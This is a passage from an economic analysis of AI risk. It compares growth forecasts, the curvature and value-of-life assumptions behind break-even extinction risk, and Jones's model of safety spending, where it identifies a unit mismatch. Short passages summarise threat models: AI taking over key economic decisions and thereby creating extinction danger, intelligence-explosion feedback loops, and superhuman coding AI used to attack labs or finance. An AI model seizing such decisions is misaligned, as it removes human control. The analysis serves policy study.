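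Task-based estimates are far lower. They start from the tasks that AI can already do or help with, and multiply those tasks' share of the economy by the cost savings. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, the output obtained from given amounts of labour and capital. He thinks that most exposed tasks are low in value or that AI can't yet do them reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel get 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Aghion and Bunel expect their gains to fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas, as the larger estimates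 assume.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, include automated research and still get slow growth for decades. In their model, production requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so the scarcest task limits output. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

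(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent at σ = 0.3, their preferred value. They put all cognitive labour at a third of GDP. Automating it without limit raises GDP by about 18 percent at σ = 0.3, by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and by a factor of 3.4 at σ = 0.75. At σ = 1 output becomes infinite.

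If such a rise happened overnight and growth then continued at 2 percent, the break-even risk would be 1.2 percent at σ = 0.3, 2.5 percent at σ = 0.5 and 5.1 percent at σ = 0.75. In the reference case, the elasticity therefore matters about as much as the choice between 3 and 10 percent growth.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they estimate for American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. For the next 75 years, this path looks the same whether or not machines eventually take over every task. If the whole economy instead improves like the computer sector, where the gap is 9.5 points, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes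 infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The historical estimate relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in which years, a measurement the paper itself calls heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the gap for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The draft is marked preliminary, and its numbers appear to be changing. The March 2026 version has growth of nearly 10 percent in 2040, while Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, quotes 13 percent for the fastest scenario.

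The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner. If growth stays at 2 percent until 2040, the break-even risk today is 3.1 percent with a jump to 13 percent and 3.7 percent with a jump to 30 percent. The gap between the two growth rates looks enormous to growth economists, but it hardly changes the advice.

### Explosions and forecasts

Other models allow much faster growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two claims that people often confuse. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI systems alone are enough to speed up AI progress, even with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. In an intelligence explosion, AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The paper allows for shortages of people, computing power or data to break the feedback loop, but also for higher output to pay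 for more computing power and data, which eases the shortages. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in software alone, in which better AI enlarges the research workforce that builds the next AI. It also lists computing power and data as possible limits.

A modeller still needs a theory of how AI capabilities turn into consumption. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result with a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become infinite despite the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

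Surveys of forecasts avoid the need to choose a model. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in each group was annual GDP growth of about 2.5 percent in the years to 2030. Respondents also considered a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. For the late 2040s, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent in that scenario, with a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 1 to 7 percent. Superforecasters expected 4 percent and AI experts 5.3 percent. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent probability.

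Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, less about whether it will arrive. If that is right, better forecasts of AI capabilities will not settle how large a growth boost the models should assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes the divide largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

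The forecasts cover total GDP, so they can't be used directly in the reference case. One way to convert them is to subtract the 1.7 percent long-run growth in official and private baseline forecasts and add the difference to the reference rate of 2 percent. That turns the economists' 3.5 percent into 3.8 percent and the AI experts' 5.3 percent into 5.6 percent. The next table treats each estimate as a gain in consumption that starts today.

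| Estimate | What AI adds | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points a year for ten years | 0.04% |
| Penn Wharton | 3.7% more GDP by 2075 | Under 0.3% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.5 to 1.3 points a year for ten years | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Jones and Tonetti, business as usual | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 | Under 1% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid scenario | 1.8 points a year, lasting | 2.3% |
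| Karger and colleagues, AI experts, rapid scenario | 3.6 points a year, lasting | 3.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-sector pace | Infinite income before 2060 | About 4% |
| Jones | Growth of 10% | 4.9% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Growth of 20% to 30% | 5.9% to 6.3% |

The two Jones and Tonetti rows are approximate because they come from a smooth curve drawn through the published points on their income paths. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 150, but the four highest estimates all fall between 3.5 and 6.3 percent. For the reference planner, it matters whether AI will have a large effect on growth, but the exact size of a large effect makes little difference.

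### Productivity data and share prices

We can't yet tell from measured productivity which rows are right. Karger and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Firm-level studies show gains, but any effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. Even a clear gain from today's AI would be weak evidence about systems that replace researchers.

Share prices are hard to turn into growth forecasts, even though investors have money at stake. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a singularity that raises total consumption by half but halves the fraction that goes to the typical household, whose consumption therefore falls by a quarter. AI shares do well in that event, so households buy them as insurance. In the model, a 1 percent chance of a singularity is enough to make AI shares cost about twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares. High prices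 may therefore reflect fear of losing out as well as hope of growth. Extinction risk lowers the shares' value as insurance, because nobody would be left to collect. To get a growth forecast from share prices, a modeller would have to know the extinction risk and how the gains will be divided.

AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface, where Chen reports that one of the propositions is wrong as stated. The error concerns whether households would block AI development, so it doesn't affect this argument, but the numbers should be taken as an illustration.

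### Late, short and one-off boosts

In the reference case, the boost starts immediately and never ends. The table below relaxes both assumptions, but the gamble still takes place at the date of adoption. Before and after the boost, consumption grows at the usual 2 percent.

| Consumption with AI | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|
| 10% growth from today, for ever | 4.9% |
| 10% growth from year 10 | 3.3% |
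| 10% growth from year 20 | 2.3% |
| 10% growth for the first 20 years only | 4.5% |
| 10% growth for the first 5 years only | 2.3% |
| Infinite consumption from year 10 | 4.9% |
| One-off rise of 18% | 1.2% |

Delaying the growth boost by ten years is much worse for the planner than losing it permanently after 20 years. By year 20 people are more than seven times as rich as today, so further growth adds little to their utility. Extra consumption is worth most in the first ten years, when their income is still fairly close to today's. Infinite consumption that arrives in ten years is worth no more than 10 percent growth that starts now. The date of a singularity matters more than whether it is a true singularity or just very fast growth.

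These figures assume that humanity faces all the danger at adoption but gets the growth boost later. If the danger also arrives in year 10, the break-even risk is 4.0 percent. This is still below 4.9 percent because ten years of ordinary growth have made people richer, so they gain less from the boost. A model therefore needs separate dates for the boost and the danger.

### From GDP to consumption

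Growth models usually produce a path for GDP, but the planner cares about consumption. The two can follow different paths because faster growth can require investing more of output, which leaves less to consume. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the growth rate rises with the share of output that goes into new machines. Suppose people now consume 80 percent of output, and growth of 10 percent requires cutting this to 50 percent. Consumption then starts at five-eighths of its old level before growing, and the break-even risk falls from 4.9 to 3.5 percent.

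How the growth is distributed can matter even more. If the whole boost goes to one person in ten while everyone else stays on 2 percent growth, average income eventually grows at close to 10 percent, but the break-even risk is only 0.5 percent, because everyone bears the risk and only a tenth of the population benefits. In Chen's example the typical household ends up poorer, and a planner who counted only that household would refuse the AI even if it were safe. Karger and colleagues cite work by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. In the rapid scenario, their own economists expect the richest tenth of American households to hold 80 percent of wealth by 2050.

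### When the fastest growth comes with the most danger

So far the growth boost has varied while the probability of catastrophe has stayed fixed, but Jones expects the two to rise together. Growiec and Prettner build this link into their model. They argue that the economy can grow at the speed of its hardware only if AI takes over the main decisions, because people are too slow to make them. In their account, that takeover also creates the danger.

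In one version of the model, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at its minimum level of 1, the expected time to extinction is √(π/(2εg)) years, where g is the growth rate of consumption and ε is how strongly the hazard responds to log consumption. At ε = 0.001, humanity can expect to last 125 years if consumption grows by 10 percent a year and 72 years if it grows by 30 percent. With curvature of 1.5 or 2, the planner accepts AI only if ε is too small for the computation to distinguish from zero.

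In a simpler invented example of how this changes the break-even rule, each percentage point of growth above 2 percent adds half a percentage point of one-time extinction risk. Growth of 5 percent carries a risk of 1.5 percent, and the planner accepts. At 10 percent growth the risk is 4 percent, still below the threshold of 4.9 percent. At 30 percent growth the risk is 14 percent, above the threshold of 6.3 percent, and the planner refuses. The planner switches to refusing at growth of about 12.6 percent, because the threshold levels off as growth gets faster while the risk keeps rising. If this planner could choose the growth rate, it would pick about 5.6 percent. A planner with log utility would pick 95 percent a year and accept a 46 percent chance of extinction.

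Surveys offer some evidence that faster AI progress and higher risk go together. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk by 2100 at 10 percent under rapid progress and 2 percent under slow progress. Growth forecasts for a similar rapid scenario imply break-even risks of 2.3 percent (economists) and 3.5 percent (AI experts). The 10 percent risk is above both, so the reference planner refuses to adopt AI. It would adopt if the risk were 2 percent, as in the slow scenario. The comparison is rough, because different people made the two sets of forecasts and the panel's definition of catastrophe includes outcomes short of extinction.

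The correlation may not hold in the other direction, because slow growth does not guarantee safety. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, weak links delay the large gains, since growth takes off only once nearly all of them are removed, but they may bring the risks forward. Breaking one link can be enough to do great harm, for instance if somebody uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack a virology lab or the financial system. In the reference case, 10 percent growth that starts in 20 years justifies taking a risk of only 2.3 percent today. A modeller who lowers the growth boost because of bottlenecks should not automatically lower the catastrophe probability too.

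## How curvature and the value of life are set

The constant ū and the curvature γ in the utility function strongly affect how much risk the planner accepts for faster growth. Jones fits ū to a single observation and sets γ by convention.

### One observed point

Modelers choose ū to match the observed value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, give the example of someone who would pay $600 to lower this year's risk of dying by one in 10,000, which implies a value of $6 million. Most estimates come from comparing the wages of workers in safer and more dangerous jobs, adjusting for education and other differences, to estimate how much extra pay goes with the extra danger.

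Jones uses about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years. That is $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth 6.25 years of consumption, which he rounds to 6. For each γ above 1 he then picks the ū that makes v(c) equal 6 at today's consumption:

ū = 6 + 1/(γ − 1).

This gives ū = 106 at γ = 1.01, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. With log utility, ū is 6. All these curves give a year of life the same value for the average American today, but different values for people at other consumption levels. The table shows these values in years of the person's own consumption.

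| Consumption per person | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 3.7 | Below zero | Below zero |
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| $40,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $80,000 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| $400,000 | 8.3 | 69 | 650 |

Growth of 10 percent a year would take average consumption to $400,000 in 23 years. A year of life would then be worth $3.3 million with log utility, $28 million at γ = 2 and $260 million at γ = 3. Nobody can check these figures, because no society has ever been that rich.

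The low end of the table is easier to check, and the higher curvatures give implausible results there. At γ = 2, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, so the planner would treat their lives as worse than death. At γ = 3 the cutoff is about $11,100. Hammitt and Robinson put average income in Sub-Saharan Africa at about $1,900 in 2007, and people there plainly want to go on living. This is a reason for caution about using the formula far from the consumption level where Jones fitted it, though it doesn't directly affect a planner who considers only average Americans getting richer.

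The fitted point is uncertain because estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5 million for the United States in 2022 dollars. *The Value of Statistical Life*, which pools earlier meta-analyses, has a central value of $7.0 million and a 90 percent interval from $2.4 million to $11.2 million. The next table keeps Jones's 40 years and $40,000 and changes only the VSL.

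| Value of a statistical life | v(c) today | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $11.2 million | 7.0 | 4.3% |
| $10 million (Jones, rounded) | 6 | 4.9% |
| $8.5 million | 5.3 | 5.4% |
| $7.0 million | 4.4 | 6.4% |
| $2.4 million | 1.5 | 14% |

The bottom row is more plausible than it looks. Researchers are less likely to report wage studies that find dangerous jobs pay the same or less. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, calculate that correcting for this lowers the average wage-based estimate of the value of life by 70 to 80 percent. The same cut would reduce Jones's $10 million to between $2 million and $3 million and give a break-even risk of 12 to 16 percent. Under the run-time rule, the reference planner never uses an AI with a hazard of 2 percent a year, but would run it for nearly nine years if v(c) were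 1.5.

Jones's division by 40 pushes the other way, because it treats a year of life in the 2060s as worth as much as next year. If people discount the future at 3 percent, 40 years are worth only about 23 years today, so each year is worth $433,000, v(c) is 10.8, and the break-even risk falls to 2.9 percent. Jones's earlier paper *Life and Growth* used a v(c) of 3.5, based on $125,000 per life-year and consumption of $36,000, which would put the break-even risk at 7.7 percent.

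### What γ does to the advice

The next table applies both rules with v(c) back at 6. Growth is 10 percent with AI, and the run-time rule uses a hazard of 1 percent a year. Jones reports the results for curvatures of 1, 2 and 3, and the other two rows use the same formulas.

| γ | Break-even risk | Years of AI use | Total risk over those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for break-even) | 35% | 40 | 33% |
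| 1.2 | 20% | 16 | 14% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 8.1 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.4 | 2.4% |

Most of the change occurs between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5. A planner who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, the latest AI Impacts median, would adopt AI at γ = 1.2, be nearly indifferent at 1.5, and refuse at 2. Economists regard all three values as ordinary.

### Evidence from saving, work, insurance and shares

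In Jones's utility function, γ sets how much people dislike risk to their consumption, how much they dislike their consumption changing from year to year, and how fast the value of life rises as they get richer. Economists have estimated γ from several kinds of behaviour, and one value may not fit them all.

Economists can estimate γ from saving, which shows how willing people are to delay consumption. A one-point rise in the interest rate makes planned consumption growth one point faster at γ = 1, but only half a point faster at γ = 2. They can also estimate γ from working hours. When wages rise, an hour's work buys more, but each extra purchase is worth less to a richer worker. In the simplest model these effects cancel at γ = 1, and above 1 people work less as their wages rise. In 2006 the economist Raj Chetty applied this idea to the results of 33 labour-supply studies and estimated a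 mean γ of about 1. A value above 2 would require higher wages to cut working hours more sharply than any of those studies found.

People's choices about insurance and shares show how much they dislike risk. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of losing a tenth of their consumption would pay up to about 10 percent more than the expected loss to insure against it if γ = 2, and about 27 percent more if γ = 5. Shares return more than bonds on average, and because consumption doesn't fluctuate much, it takes a high γ to explain the gap. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) cites a survey in which the lowest estimates of risk aversion are about 1 and many are above 5.

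Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from how consumption changes over time. They conclude that publication bias inflates these estimates, and that the values economists choose for their models are higher still. After correcting for the bias, they get a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

Jones's γ = 2 is defensible, but convention is a weak reason for it if modellers habitually choose values above the estimates. The finance figures come from ordinary ups and downs in consumption and asset returns. Adopting AI is also a gamble, but it is between death and a several-fold rise in income, so those figures may be less relevant than they seem.

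### A test from the value of life

There is a more direct test, because γ also determines how the value of a statistical life changes with income. In money, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c). If consumption rises by 1 percent, u(c) rises by 1/v percent, from the definition of v, and u′(c) falls by γ percent. The value of a year of life therefore rises by

γ + 1/v percent.

The income elasticity of the value of life is γ + 1/v. With v at 6, it is 1.17 for log utility (γ = 1), 2.17 for γ = 2 and 3.17 for γ = 3. The 1/v term shrinks as people get richer, so the elasticity should fall towards γ but never below it.

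Most published estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life are closer to 1 than to 2. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* pools 276 studies from 49 countries and finds elasticities from 0.5 to 1.5, mostly at or slightly above 1. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* reports 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, which uses surveys instead of wages, estimates about 0.55 for richer countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

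Comparisons of the same country over time give higher income elasticities. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (Costa and Kahn 2004) estimates 1.5 to 1.7 for the United States. In Taiwan between 1982 and 1997, the value of a statistical life rose fivefold, while household earnings rose by 60 percent and GDP per person by a factor of about two and a half. Hammitt and colleagues calculate that this implies an elasticity between two and five if income explains the whole rise. But this comparison may mislead, because a worker's value of a statistical life depends partly on which job the worker chose. When Hammitt and colleagues instead estimate the value for each worker in each year and relate it to household income and the workers' characteristics, the elasticity drops to between 0.65 and 0.91.

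Subtracting 1/v, or 0.17, from an estimated elasticity gives the γ it implies. The next table does this for each estimate and uses the resulting γ in the reference case. One of the estimates, reviewed by Hammitt and Robinson, is from Kniesner and colleagues, who studied American workers at different points in the wage distribution and found an elasticity of 2.24 near the bottom, 1.23 near the top and 1.44 on average.

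| Estimate | Elasticity | Implied γ | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States, pooled wage studies | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Any risk short of certainty |
| Hammitt and colleagues, Taiwan, adjusted for job choice | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.5 to 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| OECD, most estimates | 1 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 80% to 48% |
| Kniesner and colleagues, average | 1.44 | 1.3 | 16% |
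| Costa and Kahn | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 14% to 10% |
| Taiwan, unadjusted | 2 to 5 | 1.8 to 4.8 | 6.1% to 0.7% |

The top two rows are extreme because welfare becomes infinite when γ is below 0.8 and consumption grows by 10 percent a year forever, since utility then grows faster than discounting shrinks it. An elasticity of exactly 1, which the OECD recommends as the default for policy, keeps v(c) at 6 however rich people become. Under the run-time rule, a planner would then never switch the AI off if the hazard is below 1.67 percent a year, even though extinction eventually becomes certain, and would never switch it on if the hazard is higher. A lower value of life makes this worse, because 1/v is larger and the implied γ smaller.

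Few people would accept this as advice, and there are good reasons not to take the test quite literally. The planner needs to know how the value of life changes as a whole society gets richer over time, and the pooled data provide little evidence about that. When the OECD uses only changes within countries, the elasticity is 1.6, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8, which includes every γ that Jones considers. Hammitt and colleagues also cite Evans and Smith, who show that the elasticity can be lower than γ if people can vary their working hours.

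Health spending offers some support for a higher γ. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, show that with standard preferences people choose to spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer. *Life and Growth* reports that, on one measure, American health spending per person rose 4.67 percent a year between 1950 and 2009, while other consumption rose 1.84 percent. Better treatments could also have caused this, and Jones notes that market failures and programmes such as Medicare make it doubtful that actual spending is what people would ideally choose.

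On balance the estimates favour a γ between about 1 and 1.5 for incomes near today's, which would raise the reference planner's break-even risk from 4.9 percent to somewhere between 10 and 36 percent. That range assumes that the same γ holds at incomes nobody has had. Suppose instead that a planner's utility is logarithmic until consumption reaches ten times today's level, and that further consumption adds nothing. No study of wages or savings near today's income could distinguish this planner from one with ordinary log utility, yet the break-even risk is 12 percent for this planner and 36 percent for the ordinary one.

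### Longer lives

Uncertainty about γ matters less if AI also helps people live longer. Jones considers an AI that cuts annual mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The combined discount rate r falls from 2 to 1.5 percent. At γ = 2, the ceiling term ū/r rises from 350 to 467, welfare with AI is 458 instead of 342, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent.

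When longer lives are included, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3, and from 35 to 57 percent at γ = 1.01. Extra consumption can only bring people closer to the upper limit of utility, while a longer life gives them more years near it. Jones notes that mortality gains are in the same units as extinction risk. The planner would accept a 26 percent risk for the longer lives alone, with growth still at 2 percent.

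Even cutting mortality from 1 to 0.9 percent doubles the reference threshold, to 9.7 percent. Delay also lowers the threshold less for mortality gains than for growth. If the halving of mortality comes only after 20 years of 10 percent growth, the threshold is still 23 percent, whereas a growth boost that starts in 20 years justifies a risk of only 2.3 percent.

There is very little evidence for any particular reduction in mortality. Jones points to protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of medical images, and argues that an AI able to raise growth to 10 percent would surely reduce mortality too. That seems likely, but it doesn't establish whether mortality would fall by a twentieth or a half. A planner who believes in a 10 percent extinction risk would refuse the AI in the first case and accept it in the second.

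### The discount rate

In the run-time rule the discount rate cancels out. In the break-even rule it matters, and whether a lower rate makes the planner more cautious depends on whether AI reduces mortality. Jones shows this for an AI that brings infinite consumption at once. Without mortality gains, the break-even risk is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where g₀ is growth without AI. At γ = 2 and the reference discount rate this is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 percent. Jones then lowers the discount rate net of births, ρ − b, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, so that r is 0.55 percent, and the threshold drops to 3.1 percent. As r approaches zero, so does the threshold, because the planner is risking an endless future in which ordinary growth would make people rich anyway.

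| Discount rate net of births | No mortality gain | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

With mortality halved, the lower rate has the opposite effect. The combined rate r is still 0.55 percent without AI, but only 0.05 percent with it. The planner therefore counts the equivalent of 182 years (1/r) without AI and 2,000 years with it, so almost any gamble looks good. The 91 percent threshold is fragile because it comes from dividing by a number very close to zero. If AI reduced mortality to 0.6 percent instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 74 percent.

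### Extinction as a sum of deaths

In all these thresholds, the harm from extinction equals the total harm from the individual deaths. At least two arguments support the common intuition that extinction is worse than that.

In Jones's model the population changes at a fixed percentage rate, so if a tenth of humanity dies, the population stays a tenth smaller for ever than it would otherwise have been. Real populations can recover from losing a tenth of their members but not from extinction, so the model exaggerates the harm of the smaller disaster relative to the larger one. Another problem is that the $10 million value of life comes from the extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Those workers expect their family, friends and country to carry on if they die, so the extra pay doesn't measure what they would want for a risk that everyone dies.

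Some philosophers think the loss of future generations in a catastrophe would matter far more than the deaths it caused. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reply that many people reject this premise, and that a government acting on it would have to impose extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that democratic governments should instead use standard cost-benefit analysis and count only the deaths of present people, which they think is enough to justify spending much more on prevention than governments do now.

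In the reference case, the disagreement over whether to count future people has a modest effect on the break-even risk. Suppose births add 1 percent a year to the population, so that the planner's discount rate ρ is 2 percent. Counting only people now alive removes births from the sum and raises r from 2 to 3 percent. The break-even risk then goes from 4.9 to 5.5 percent, or from 29 to 22 percent if AI halves mortality. The disagreement matters much more when the planner doesn't discount. Present people will die eventually, so their possible loss is limited, and if only they count, the break-even risk for 10 percent growth is 3.5 percent without mortality gains and 52 percent with them. A planner who gives future generations equal weight would accept no risk for growth alone.

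Whether longer lives would persuade that planner to accept risk depends on an assumption about births. Jones gives an example without discounting in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their life expectancy doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a risk of up to 50 percent for it. He offers this as evidence that his mortality result doesn't depend on permanently faster population growth, but the example still relies on the population doubling. If births fell as lives lengthened and kept the population constant, the total number of years lived would not change. The planner would then gain nothing from longer lives and would again accept no risk, although people alive today would still gain a great deal.

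## How effective safety spending is assumed to be

So far the planner could only accept or refuse a given probability of catastrophe. Governments and AI companies can also pay to lower it, and how much they should pay depends on how much risk the money removes, which nobody has measured. Jones assumes a value and varies it, while Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, infers one from forecasters' judgments. Their values for how much a dollar of safety spending reduces risk differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

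### Jones's spending model

In the 2025 spending model of Jones, a one-time extinction risk strikes at the end of a period of T years, which is ten years in the baseline. Until then, the planner divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. If humanity survives, people go on to enjoy the rest of their lives, which have utility V, discounted by β. The planner maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

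where δ(x) is the extinction risk that remains after spending x. At the best level of spending, the last dollar is worth the same in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)·c gives a rule with three factors:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)·c).

Jones makes a rough estimate of the share of income worth spending on safety by multiplying three factors. The first, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent, which he sets at 0.01. The second is the risk itself, which he sets at 1 percent. The third is the value of people's remaining lives in years of consumption, which he sets at 180 because $10 million is about 180 times average consumption of $56,000. The product is 1.8 percent, so he suggests that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be worthwhile.

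For the full calculation he needs to know how risk falls as spending rises, and he assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

With no spending the risk is δ₀, and with unlimited spending it falls to (1 − φ)δ₀, so φ is the mitigable share, the fraction of the risk that spending can remove. N is the number of people, and α sets how fast the risk falls as spending rises. Since α is hard to interpret, Jones sets it through ξ, the fraction of the mitigable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, using αN = −T ln(1 − ξ).

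In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and T is ten years. A year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 percent. Because the danger comes in ten years, when a 40-year-old has only 30 years left, the 180 shrinks to 135, and discounting at 1 percent a year brings it to 122. With curvature of 2 and income set at 1, the planner's condition becomes

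e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − x)².

Both sides equal 3.0 at x = 0.158, so the planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Spending, share of GDP | Mitigable risk removed | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9% | 33% | 0.93% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8% | 76% | 0.39% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2% | 15% | 0.93% |
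| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5% | 87% | 0.57% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 80% | 1.20% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3% | 44% | 0.78% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2% | 75% | 0.62% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 44% | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 76% | 0.62% |
| Future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% | 87% | 0.56% |

Spending peaks at 15.9 percent of GDP when ξ is 0.47, close to the baseline value of 0.5, and falls as ξ moves away from that peak in either direction. When ξ is low, a dollar removes too little risk to be worth much. When ξ is high, a modest budget removes most of the mitigable risk, so the planner spends less and still ends up safer.

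The mitigable share, φ, works differently, because raising it always gives the planner more risk to remove. It enters the condition only as a multiplier of the risk and the value of life, so halving φ would give 8.3 percent, the same result the table shows for halving either of the other two.

### When the planner spends nothing

The planner spends nothing if even the first dollar is worth more as consumption than as safety. Setting x to zero in the condition gives

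αN × φδ₀ × βV/u′(y) < 1.

Jones calls the part after αN the willingness to pay. It is what people would give to remove all the mitigable risk, and in the baseline it is about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Since αN is roughly ξT for small ξ, the condition is approximately

ξT × willingness to pay < 1.

At baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, or 4.2 without the approximation, so the planner spends a lot. If only one input changes, spending drops to zero when ξ is below 15 percent, φ is below 12 percent, or the ten-year risk is below 0.24 percent. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent risk by 2100 comes to about 0.05 percent over ten years, so a planner who uses their estimate would spend nothing.

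### A mismatch in the units

These results are inconsistent in dollar terms. Eliminating the mitigable half of a 1 percent risk is worth at most 0.5 percent of $10 million, or $50,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000 a year for ten years costs about $88,000 and removes only two-thirds of that mitigable risk, which is worth about $33,000, so no planner who counts only present people should choose it.

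The March 2025 draft appears to mix two time units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income, so that one year's GDP is x = 1/10, but he measures the value of remaining life in single years of consumption. This makes safety spending look ten times as valuable as it is. In his introduction, he does spread the cost over time, and suggests that avoiding the entire 1 percent risk is worth 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works. The baseline optimum is higher, at 15.8 percent, although it removes only a third of the risk.

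Matching the units removes the factor T from the condition for spending nothing, which becomes roughly

ξ × willingness to pay < 1.

The left side is now 0.3 in the baseline, or 0.42 without the approximation. The first dollar of safety spending therefore buys survival worth only 42 cents, so the planner spends nothing. The planner also spends nothing in every other row of the table except the last, where spending falls from 29.5 to 4.9 percent of GDP. Jones's simulations over many parameter values use the same equation.

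Large spending is still justified if the risk is larger. With matched units, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a ten-year risk of 10 percent, which is the latest AI Impacts median if we read it as a chance of extinction within a decade. Optimal spending is zero until the risk reaches 2.4 percent, and it reaches 1 percent of GDP at a risk of 2.6 percent. For the baseline risk of 1 percent with half of it mitigable, no value of ξ justifies spending more than 2.2 percent of GDP a year.

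The shape of the risk function matters too. ξ describes the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, about $29 trillion for the United States. The formula then fixes the return on the first billion, because it assumes that every dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining mitigable risk. In the baseline, the first 1 percent of a year's GDP removes 0.7 percent of the mitigable risk. Suppose instead that it removes 10 percent, because researchers do the most useful work first, and that returns then fall so that a full year's GDP still removes half. ξ is unchanged, but the first 1 percent of GDP now buys a risk reduction worth 6 percent of GDP. A planner most needs to know the return on the first small amounts, which ξ doesn't measure.

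### The Covid comparison

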